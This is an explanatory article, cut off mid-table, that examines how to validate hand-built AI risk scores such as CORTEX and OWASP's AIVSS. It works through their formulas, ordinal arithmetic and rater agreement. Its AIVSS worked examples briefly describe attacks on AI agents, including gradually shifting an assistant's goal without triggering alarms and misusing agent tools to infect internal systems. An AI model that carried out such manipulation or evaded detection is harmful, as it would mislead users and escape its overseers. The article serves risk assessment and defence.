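# Validating hand-built composite risk scores for AI safety decisions

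## What a hand-built risk score is and what it means to validate one

A hand-built risk score is a single number that combines several pieces of information about a case, using formulas and weights that its designers chose by judgement. Organisations use such scores to decide which cases deserve attention first and which may go ahead. For instance, software security teams rate newly found flaws from 0 to 10, and some now rate AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools with limited supervision) similarly before release. Validating a score means gathering evidence that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Some evidence shows only that a score is consistent, meaning that its parts fit together and different assessors arrive at the same number. A consistent score may still have no relation to which systems go on to cause harm.

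### From indicators to a decision

Most scores of this sort share a structure. The inputs are indicators, x₁ to xₙ, each of them one measured or judged property of the case, such as how often users report incidents. Designers apply a transform tᵢ to each indicator, which may rescale it, cap it or take its exponential, and so obtain uᵢ = tᵢ(xᵢ). They give each transformed indicator a weight wᵢ. An aggregation rule A, often a plain sum, combines the results into a score S, and a threshold τ turns the score into a decision:

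S = A(w₁u₁, …, wₙuₙ)

Decision: review if S ≥ τ, release if S < τ

Suppose a company scores its AI agents from 0 to 100 and holds back for review any agent that scores 60 or more. The score is a weighted sum of three indicators, multiplied by 100. The figures below are invented.

| Indicator | Transform | Weight | Booking agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents per 1,000 sessions | Cap at 10, divide by 10 | 0.5 | 6 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.10 |
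| Degree of autonomy, judged from 0 to 4 | Divide by 4 | 0.3 | 3 → 0.75 | 4 → 1.00 |
| Tools that can change data | Cap at 5, divide by 5 | 0.2 | 2 → 0.40 | 5 → 1.00 |
| Score | | | 60.5 | 55.0 |

The booking agent goes to review and the company releases the coding agent. The designers chose the three indicators, the caps, the weights and the threshold, and only the indicators' raw values came from elsewhere. Had they set the weights at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores would have been 58.5 and 64.0, and the two decisions would have been reversed. Nothing in the example favours either set of weights, because the designers consulted no record of outcomes. Outcomes here are the harmful events the score is meant to predict, established independently of the score.

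A model fitted to outcomes starts from such a record. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, work with data on 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. Their model is a logistic regression, which computes a probability of death p from predictors such as age and blood pressure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

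People choose the predictors and the form of the equation, and the fitting procedure then finds the coefficients b, or weights, that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. A fitted model can overfit, which means it picks up chance patterns in the data at hand. When Collins and colleagues refitted their model on small samples, with ten meaningless predictors mixed in, its apparent ability to tell patients who died from patients who survived ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 on the full data. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hand-built score cannot overfit outcomes that its designers never saw, but the designers also could not use those outcomes to correct a badly chosen weight.

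An estimated probability of harm refers to a specific event, period and population, as in "an agent of this type has a 2% chance of leaking customer data within a year of release". It can come from a fitted model or from a panel of experts without one. The booking agent's score of 60.5 is not a probability, although it is on a scale from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage. The company could double every score and move its threshold to 120 without changing any decisions, whereas doubling accurate probabilities would make them inaccurate.

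### Four uses and the claims they make

**Ordering cases for human review** is the least demanding use of a score. Cases with higher scores need only be more likely, on the whole, to end in harm than cases with lower ones, and a person looks at each case before anything final happens. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a founding paper of modern test theory, allowed even an unvalidated test a similarly limited role. The test could suggest things about a person for other evidence to confirm, but it could not justify "terminal decisions". A score can exceed this role without anyone noticing. If the review queue is so long that nobody reaches the bottom, the score has in effect released the cases there.

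**Gating a deployment** means using a threshold on the score, τ, to decide whether a system is deployed. This assumes that the harm from systems below τ is tolerable and that systems above it are dangerous enough to justify holding them back. Even a perfect ranking cannot establish this. Ten agents ranked in exact order of danger could have the same scores whether their yearly chances of serious harm ran from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 1% to 10%. A gate is also a policy, and people change their behavior in response to it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a predictor may estimate outcomes accurately without any evidence that acting on its scores improves them. In the invented company, a developer trying to avoid review could merge five tools into one with the same powers, which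 would lower the score without reducing the danger.

**Stating a probability** is a stronger claim still. If the company says that agents scoring 60 have a 6% chance of a serious incident within a year, then about six in every hundred such agents should have one, and the stated probability must also match the incident rate at every other score the company converts. A probability is useful because a decision maker can weigh it against potential losses and benefits, and can move the threshold when the losses change.

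**Certifying that a severe risk lies below a limit** is the most demanding use. The claim might be that the chance of a mass-casualty event is under one in 100,000 a year. Such events have little or no record, and the claim covers every route to the harm, including routes that no indicator measures. An agent that scores 5 on the company's scale has few reported incidents, little autonomy and few tools. It might still give a user working instructions for making a pathogen, because the scale has no indicator for dangerous knowledge.

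### A score inside a release process

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an example of a score that mixes these uses. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, issued version 0.8 in March 2026. AIVSS starts from the standard severity rating of a software flaw, known as CVSS, and raises it according to how autonomous and well connected the affected AI agent is. Each vulnerability gets a score from 0 to 10.

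OWASP tells security teams to treat the AIVSS ranking as the main input when they decide what to fix first. Its guidance also applies the scores to release decisions. A classification committee of security, privacy and engineering staff places each agentic system in a High, Moderate or Low risk class before deployment and again at major changes, using AIVSS scores together with "qualitative judgment". The class determines how deeply the organisation tests the system before release, and whether the system needs extra red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) or human approval of its actions. It also determines whether the decision must go up to a release committee or a senior governance board. The governance board decides which classes of use the organisation permits, and in which environments.

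The release guidance sets no score at which a system becomes High. The classes also apply to whole systems, while AIVSS scores individual vulnerabilities, so a committee with a dozen scored vulnerabilities has to use its own judgment to choose one class. To validate the gate, someone would therefore have to show that the scores rank vulnerabilities well and also study how committees use them, including whether two committees with the same scores choose the same class.

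OWASP rules out averaging AIVSS scores because they are not interval data. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so the step from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as the step from 30 to 31. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 in AIVSS may not match the step from 9.0 to 10.0 in real damage, so an average of several scores has no clear meaning. OWASP advises users to read the severity band instead of the decimals: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 then count as equal because both are Critical, while 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High) call for different treatment.

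That advice depends heavily on the boundaries between bands. OWASP adopted them from CVSS for consistency, while warning that scores in the two systems are not directly comparable. Consistency makes the bands easier to use, but it is not evidence that harm becomes markedly worse at 7.0.

Ordinal indicators also cause trouble earlier in the pipeline. The autonomy levels in the invented example run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, but the assessors judged only which level was higher. The labels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 would express the same judgements. If the company used those labels and divided by 8 instead of 4, the booking agent's score would fall from 60.5 to 53.0, while the coding agent's would stay at 55.0. Without learning anything new about either agent, the company would now release both and rank the coding agent as the riskier one.

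### Terms for the evidence

Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same case gives the same result, whether by the same person or a different one. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) describes it as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated, and notes that some error always remains. If one assessor rates the booking agent's autonomy 3 and another rates it 2, its risk score is 60.5 with the first rating and 53.0 with the second, so whether it is released depends on who scored it.

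Internal consistency is how far the parts of a score agree with one another or behave as the designers intended. For example, agents with high autonomy ratings might also tend to have many tools that can change data. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Mukundan and colleagues note, indicators can agree because they share the same institutional bias. This would happen if one optimistic product team had filled in all of them.

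An analyst can study both of these properties without knowing whether any system ever harmed anyone. The remaining terms all require outcomes.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that end in harm above cases that do not. The usual measure is the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, if we pair every agent that later leaked data with every agent that did not, and the leaking agent had the higher score in 80% of the pairs with no ties, the c statistic is 0.8.

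Calibration is how closely the probability stated for a group of cases matches the share of them in which the outcome occurs. *What is Validation?*, a Bureau of Justice Assistance guide to the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, gives the example that about 40 in 100 released prisoners with a predicted risk of 40% should reoffend. The company's raw scores can't be tested for calibration until somebody assigns probabilities to them.

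Predictive validity is how well a score predicts outcomes in cases that weren't used to build it. To study it, the company could score a hundred new agents in January, put the scores away, and compare them in December with the incidents that followed. Whether the result is good depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance illustrates this with a buyer's guide to corn seed. If only 10% of all seeds would grow, a guide whose picks grow half the time is a good one, even though that rate sounds no better than a coin flip.

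External validation tests an unchanged score on data from another place, time or population. For example, the company might share its score with a hospital group, which would apply the same weights and threshold to its own scheduling agents and record what happened. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review of predictive AI in medicine, reports that models that perform well internally often show poorer calibration and discrimination elsewhere, and that external validation studies are still relatively rare.

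### Why validation attaches to a use

Most theorists of measurement think a formula must be validated for each kind of inference drawn from it, not once for all uses. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences," and some inferences from a test may hold while others fail. Their example was a questionnaire that matched people's interests to occupations. Students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later, which supported that use of the engineering score. The same result was much weaker evidence for the art score, since interest in engineering might settle early in life and interest in art late. Similarly, a risk score that predicts data leaks could be useless for predicting fraud.

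The same paper develops the idea of construct validity, the case that a score measures the property it is named after. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association. Construct validity matters most when there is no accepted outcome to check the score against. Researchers instead derive many different predictions from a theory of the property and see which come true. A test of proneness to anxiety, for example, should correlate with sweating under threat and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class. For an AI risk score, one prediction might be that agents with high scores fail more often under red-teaming, and another that their failures become rarer when engineers remove tools. Removing tools lowers the score automatically because of how the formula is built, so only the change in failures counts as evidence.

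By 1989, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, had combined the separate kinds of validity into a single judgement. His 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* restates this view. It defines validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, and says that whether validity holds across groups and settings is always an empirical question. Messick named two standing threats. An assessment may be too narrow and leave out part of what it should cover, as the company's scale leaves out dangerous knowledge. It may also measure something irrelevant, as when reported incidents reflect both how dangerous an agent is and how diligently its users report.

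The second threat shows why a formula alone cannot be valid. If the company's score were used at a firm where nobody reports incidents, every agent there would have a zero on the heaviest indicator, none could score above 50, and all would pass the gate. The formula would be the same, but the relation between its inputs and the world would have changed. Medical statisticians have come to a similar view of models based on far more data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) bases the claim in its title on the fact that patient populations and measurement procedures vary and change over time. Collins and colleagues call it unhelpful and arguably misleading to describe a model as "validated" merely because someone has run a validation study.

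Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure. The user of a score writes out each step of the argument from the score to the decision, then finds support for each one. Strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to AI evaluation and warns that two well-supported steps may not combine into a valid argument. One study may show that a score ranks agents correctly by their failures in a test environment, and another may show that reviewers catch most failures in the cases they examine. Together these do not show that the gate is safe, because the reviewers may have examined different agents or a different sort of failure. Reynolds also gives a real example of a missing step. Vendors advertised AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations, based on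 how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) opposes this with a much simpler account, in which validity is a property of the test itself. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid in this sense whether or not anyone makes sensible decisions with it. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, compares the account to signal processing, in that the test is valid if the signal from the attribute gets through, even when other things also affect the reading. The account usefully separates a question of fact about the instrument from the many ways people might use it. But Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues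 that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the doctrine that the unobserved attributes in scientific theories really exist.

Hand-built risk scores fit the causal account badly. Heat causes the mercury in a thermometer to rise, but an agent's autonomy and access to tools are causes of danger, not effects of some underlying riskiness. Mukundan and colleagues observe that the choice and weighting of components define what a composite index represents, so there may be no separate attribute for a risk score to detect. Such a score could fail Borsboom and colleagues' test and still predict incidents well enough to order a review queue.

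Part of the dispute is about what "validity" means. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the term has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it, and that each needs its own methods. By that division, a company that showed its score measures autonomy accurately would still have to justify separately the rule that blocks a release when the score reaches 60.

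## What analysis of the formula can show

Anyone with a score's formula can find some of its faults before any outcomes are recorded. They can calculate the highest and lowest possible scores, how far each input moves the result, and which cases would swap ranks if an input changed, then compare these findings with what the designers intended. Two published scores for AI systems, CORTEX and OWASP's AIVSS, include enough detail to do this.

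### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 kinds of weakness in AI systems, from leaks of personal data to discriminatory decisions. They rate each one for likelihood, L, from 0 to 5 and for impact, I, from 1 to 5, and pass the product of the two through an exponential curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

They then add five modifiers that describe where and how the system runs, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

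Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, which is higher for a system that serves children or patients. G is the level of regulatory oversight, T is the technical exposure, E is the openness of the deployment, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. An organisation may replace the default weights with its own. The minimum score is 0.85 for Critical, 0.70 for High, 0.50 for Moderate and 0.30 for Low, and anything lower is Minimal.

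The researchers set the constant k at 3, with L and I rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to using a k of 3/25, or 0.12, with the raw ratings, whose product goes up to 25. That value reproduces every U in their scorecard to within 0.001. The rescaling is easy to miss because the scorecard lists the raw ratings. Using a k of 3 with those ratings would give a U of at least 0.95 for every weakness with a likelihood above zero.

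The scorecard is for a general-purpose chatbot open to the public. Its modifiers are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, and after weighting they add up to 0.4375. All 29 weaknesses get the same modifiers, so the formula reduces to this:

Score = 0.35U + 0.4375

| Weakness | L | I | L×I | U | Score | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback loop abuse | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.438 | Low |
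| Reinforcement misalignment | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.451 | 0.595 | Moderate |
| Tampered pretrained model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.699 | 0.682 | Moderate |
| Noisy training labels | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.763 | 0.705 | High |
| Leak of personal data | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.909 | 0.756 | High |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.950 | 0.770 | High |

A weakness with a likelihood of zero scores 0.438, and the worst possible weakness scores 0.770, so no weakness in this chatbot can be rated Minimal or Critical. The impact rating also has no effect when the likelihood is zero, so a catastrophic weakness that nobody has reported yet would score the same as an unreported minor one. For example, feedback loop abuse has an impact of 4 and UI-induced overtrust has an impact of 2, but both score 0.438.

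The score U rises more slowly as L×I grows, because the slope of the curve is k·e^(−k·L·I). Muhammad and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that combinations of high likelihood and high impact "escalate disproportionately" in the score. Raising L×I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. The researchers recommend a larger k for fields with little appetite for risk, such as healthcare, but this flattens the top of the curve further. With a k of 5 on the rescaled ratings, the step from 20 to 25 adds only 0.012.

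The mistake seems to come from economics. The researchers call their curve a concave utility function and say that it reflects risk aversion. A concave utility of wealth does express risk aversion, because each further pound lost reduces utility more than the one before. But severity is a loss, so the matching curve should get steeper as severity rises. For example, (e^(3x) − 1)/(e³ − 1), where x is L×I divided by 25, rises by 0.043 over the first five points of L×I and by 0.475 over the last five.

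Within one deployment, the shape of the curve doesn't affect the ranking. U rises whenever L×I rises, and the modifiers add the same amount to every weakness, so the final order is the order of L×I. The c statistic depends only on order, so it would be the same for the full score as for the two ratings multiplied together. For this chatbot, a score of 0.70 corresponds to an L×I of about 11.6 and a score of 0.50 to about 1.6, so a product of 12 or more is High, 2 to 11 is Moderate, and anything lower is Low. That puts 14 of the 29 weaknesses in High, 13 in Moderate and two in Low.

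The researchers say T can differ from one weakness to another, which could change the order, but their scorecard uses 0.60 for all of them. They also add a simulation that reruns the same formula with randomly varied inputs.

The modifiers do affect comparisons between deployments. The default values for facial recognition in public surveillance add up to 0.595. A weakness with zero likelihood in such a system therefore scores as high as reinforcement misalignment (training that rewards the wrong goal) does in the chatbot, where that weakness has a likelihood of 1 and the maximum impact. For a research model confined to a sandbox, the modifiers add up to about 0.358, so its worst possible weakness scores 0.690, which is lower than the score for noisy training labels in the chatbot. It may be right to lower scores that much for a sandbox, but the researchers chose the weights without any data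 on how often sandboxes fail.

The modifier G appears to move the score in the wrong direction. A higher G raises the risk score, which makes sense if regulators watch dangerous systems most closely. But the guidance for setting G assigns roughly 0.8 to an organisation with documented, repeatable processes and roughly 0.9 to one with externally audited policies. An organisation that tightened its controls enough to pass an audit would add about 0.015 to its risk score, unless R fell enough to offset the increase.

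### Where the CORTEX ratings come from

The likelihood ratings come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The stated rule gives a likelihood of 5 to weaknesses in the top quarter by number of incidents. Leaks of personal data rank fourth of the 29 weaknesses, with 35 incidents, so they should get a 5, but they get a 4. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it), reinforcement misalignment and missing audit trails have 12 incidents each, but model extraction gets a 2 and the other two get a 1. If reinforcement misalignment also had a 2, its score would be 0.682 instead of 0.595.

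The published counts also add up to only 624, although the researchers say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups. They also describe two different rules for scoring impact. The first starts every weakness at 4 and then gives a 3 to incidents that an outside tracker flags as "High Severity", which would lower the score of the worst cases. The second gives a 5 for physical harm and a 3 for hallucinations, and the scorecard seems to follow this one.

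The incident counts cannot test the score because they helped to build it. A weakness with many reports gets a high likelihood, so high scores will tend to go with many reports in the same data whether or not the score can predict anything. A fair test would use incidents that happened after the researchers took their counts, or incidents from a separate source. It would also need to account for how many systems of each kind were in use, because a very common kind of system can produce many reports even if each system rarely fails.

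Muhammad and colleagues report no test of this kind. Their demonstrations compare the score with simulated versions of itself. They do acknowledge that incident databases are affected by under-reporting and regional and sectoral biases, and that the impact ratings depend heavily on expert judgement.

### AIVSS

AIVSS takes a flaw's CVSS score, B, and adds an "uplift" for the capabilities of the AI agent that has the flaw:

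Uplift = (10 − B) × (F/10) × ThM

AIVSS = (B + Uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial or 1 for full. The ratings cover autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. ThM defaults to 0.97 and M to 1.00.

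OWASP works through ten cases. In one, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and slowly shifts its goal until it gives inaccurate answers, without setting off any alarms. The flaw has a B of 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does limited damage. Six of the ten agent factors are fully present and autonomy is partial, so F is 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding this to B gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High.

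| Case | B | F | AIVSS | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
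| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The inputs run from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four severity bands. The outputs run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are Critical and three High. Since OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, a security team with these ten findings would have seven tied for first place. OWASP picked the cases to illustrate its core risks, so they are likely to be serious, but the equation would narrow the range of scores for any set of flaws in highly capable agents.

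The reason is easier to see after some rearranging. If a stands for (F/10) × ThM and there is no mitigation, the equation becomes:

AIVSS = 10a + (1 − a)B

For the online assistant, a is about 0.63. The gap between two flaws with its factor ratings would shrink to 37% of their gap on the CVSS scale, and even a flaw with a severity of zero would score 6.3. With an F of 9.5, as in the orchestration case, every flaw scores at least 9.2, so even a trivial bug in such an agent is rated Critical.

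OWASP describes agent capabilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but its equation adds most to the mildest flaws, whereas multiplying would add most to the worst. With the online assistant's factor ratings, a flaw rated 2.1 gains 5.0 points and a flaw rated 9.4 gains 0.4. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the scale stops at 10. OWASP interprets a large increase as a sign that the danger lies in how the agent is set up, and advises engineers to restrict the agent's autonomy or tools instead of patching the flaw. This could be good advice, but it assumes that a capable agent with a minor flaw is about as dangerous as a simple program with a serious one. The ten cases don't test that assumption, because they are scenarios that OWASP scored itself.

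OWASP's own guidance also lists which factors matter most for each risk. For cascading failures, they are autonomy, interaction with other agents, unpredictability and opacity. The equation doesn't use this list and gives all ten factors equal weight, so an agent's memory counts as much towards a cascading failure as its links to other agents.

The mitigation factor limits the maximum score. The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so no finding with "strong" mitigation can exceed 6.7, which is Medium. No finding with partial mitigation can exceed 8.3, which rules out Critical. In the tool misuse case, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems. If an assessor judged the mitigation strong, the score would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, below the 7.1 of the assistant that gives inaccurate answers. If an organisation released only agents with no High or Critical findings,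 that one judgement would be enough for any agent to be released.

The result of 6.6 also conflicts with OWASP's stated design, which treats the CVSS score, here 9.4, as a "baseline risk floor" that agent capabilities can only add to. OWASP justifies the factor of 0.67 by arguing that mitigation can never remove all the risk from an agent's capabilities, but the equation applies the factor to the whole score rather than to the uplift from those capabilities. If the factor applied only to the uplift, strong mitigation would lower the tool misuse score only to 9.8.

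Some of the results support the score. A more severe flaw or a more capable agent never lowers the score if the other inputs stay the same, and the score is always between 0 and 10. OWASP's ten calculations are also correct. A score that failed these checks would be hard to defend for any purpose.

### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

Both scores use arithmetic on ordinal ratings. As with the autonomy levels in the invented company's score, a ranking is reliable only if it stays the same under any renumbering that keeps the levels in order. Rankings based on products often change. In the CORTEX scorecard, a tampered pretrained model has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, and noisy training labels have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4. The products are 10 and 12, so noisy labels rank higher. If the five impact levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the products would be 32 and 24, and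 the tampered model would rank higher.

The 29 weaknesses form 406 pairs. In 75 of them, one weakness has the higher likelihood and the other has the higher impact, so their order depends on the choice of labels. In the other 331, one weakness is at least as high on both ratings, and no relabelling can rank it below the other. Most of the ranking therefore holds whatever labels are used, provided that the ratings are right.

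An even simpler choice, the direction in which levels are numbered, can also reverse a ranking. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarised a review of 30 papers that recommend risk matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating. The reviewers found that some organisations number the levels upwards, so that a high score is bad, and others number them downwards, so that a low score is bad. If the CORTEX levels ran downwards, with 1 as the worst, the tampered model would have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1, for a product of 4. Noisy labels would have a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, for a product of 6. The tampered model would again be more urgent, because its score is lower.

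AIVSS has the same weakness, despite OWASP's rule against averaging its ordinal scores. F/10 is an average of ten ordinal ratings, with "partial" counted as 0.5, exactly halfway between "absent" and "full". If partial counted as 0.4, the cascading failures case would drop from 9.4 to 9.2, below identity impersonation, which would stay at 9.3. Both would still be Critical. But if partial counted as 0.25, two of the ten cases would change bands. Critical systems interaction, in which an agent shuts down a city's water supply, would go from Critical to High, and goal manipulation from High to Medium.

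*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compares the priority levels in risk matrices with the quantitative risks behind them. It finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. The top impact level in CORTEX, for instance, covers both leaks of personal data and physical harm, so a leaked email address and a death could both be rated 5. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that this matters most when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others, because the ranking may hide that difference.

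Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones tend to be severe. In an invented example, a company calls a hazard frequent if it has at least a 50% chance of happening in a year, and severe if it would cost at least $50 million. The company rates hazards that are neither as Low, and hazards that are one or the other as Medium.

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
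| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| C | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The matrix ranks B and C above A, which has the largest expected loss. In each row the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. If every hazard the company faced followed that pattern, every Medium hazard would have a smaller expected loss than every Low one, and ranking hazards from the two levels at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

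The CORTEX scorecard does not currently fit this worst case, because the weakness with the higher likelihood also has the higher impact in 179 pairs and the lower impact in only 75. But the worst case is plausible for AI systems in general, since a chatbot may make small factual errors every day and only rarely cause serious harm.

### Conventions, and what the algebra leaves open

A defender of these scores can accept all of this and still find them useful. Julian Talbot (2018) lists many limitations of risk matrices, including those Cox identified, but also argues that the matrices prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, bring some consistency to priorities and keep risk workshops on track. These benefits don't require precise measurement. A security team with 300 open findings has to choose which to address first, and a written rule that everyone applies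 the same way and can criticise may well be better than letting the most forceful person decide.

This is a reasonable defence of a score used for triage, with two qualifications. A triage rule has to separate cases, but AIVSS put seven of its ten examples in one band. The benefits of having a convention also need evidence. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. A test could give the same findings to teams with and without the score and compare how soon they fix the dangerous flaws.

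The defence is much weaker for release gates. Reviewers can use a convention to decide which finding to look at first when any order would do, but setting a threshold by convention does not make the systems below it safe enough to release.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* recommends replacing ordinal ratings with probability distributions and ratio scales, on which twice the number means twice the quantity. An assessor might estimate that a leak has a 2% to 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost between $1 million and $5 million. These figures can legitimately be multiplied. For a new kind of AI system, the estimates would often be judgements too, and they could easily be wrong. But they would have a definite meaning, so it would be easier to tell whether later events counted against them than it is with a likelihood rating of 3.

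Formal analysis can refute a designer's claim about a formula, as it does for the CORTEX curve, but it can't show whether the score predicts harm. CORTEX might predict harm quite well despite its faults. Weaknesses with many reports this year will probably have many next year, so even a crude product of likelihood and impact could give a useful ranking. Even if someone bent the curve the other way, removed the floor of 0.438 and corrected the likelihood ratings, the score could still be a poor guide to which weaknesses hurt people.

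OWASP calls the mitigation factor of 0.67 a provisional anchor from "framework design consensus", and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Algebra can show that 0.67 caps every strongly mitigated finding at Medium. But to find out whether that cap is too low, someone would have to compare incidents in agents with strong mitigations to those in similar agents without them.

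## Agreement between raters, components, experts and rival scores

An organisation with no incident records can still check a score for several kinds of agreement, each of which supports a different conclusion. Engineers can compare the software with its specification, and two assessors can score the same agent and compare results. Analysts can compare the score's components with one another, or compare its ranking with those of experts and rival scores.

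### Software checks

Tests of a scoring program usually check that results stay within bounds, that raising a risk indicator never lowers the score, and that the same inputs give the same output. They catch mistakes such as a misplaced minus sign that makes safer agents look riskier. Passing them shows that the code does what its designers intended, but that design may still measure risk poorly.

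Two versions of AIVSS illustrate this. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to score threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for AI shopping agents that pay on a user's behalf. That version averages the CVSS score, B, and the sum of the ten agent factors, F, before applying the multipliers for threat and mitigation:

AIVSS (version 0.5) = (B + F)/2 × ThM × M

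In one threat, an agent reuses a signed payment authorisation. With B at 8.9 and F at 4.0, version 0.5 gives a score of 6.3 (Medium) and version 0.8 gives 9.3 (Critical). Both formulas meet the requirements above, and a program could implement either one perfectly, so no software test would show which rating is closer to the real danger.

Some checks also cover less than they appear to. OWASP publishes a machine-readable template for AIVSS reports and says it ensures consistent calculation. Software that applies the template will reject a factor rating other than 0, 0.5 or 1, or a final score above 10. But the template contains no arithmetic, so the software would accept a report with a CVSS score of 9.4, the maximum rating on all ten factors and a final score of 0.5.

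### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of rater agreement is the share of cases that two people rate the same way. It can be misleading when most cases fall into one category, because the raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

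Suppose two assessors each rate 90 findings Medium and 10 High, and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. If each had rated half the findings High, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because the first pair agreed on only five of the 15 findings that at least one of them rated High.

Small samples can also make raters look more consistent than they are. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI incidents into categories and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. Two raters who agree 86% of the time in the long run would still agree on all 20 incidents about 5% of the time.

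CVSS is meant to give comparable scores regardless of who applies it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) with 196 people who were using CVSS to assess vulnerabilities. Each rated four of eight real vulnerabilities with version 3.1. The researchers focused on three inputs that experienced users had found difficult. Attack Vector records where the attacker has to be, User Interaction records whether a victim has to do something, and Scope records whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

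They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance that random ratings would have. If people split 60 to 40 between two options, the variance is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for random choices, so the coefficient is just 0.04.

| Input | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
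| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Intercepted connection | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
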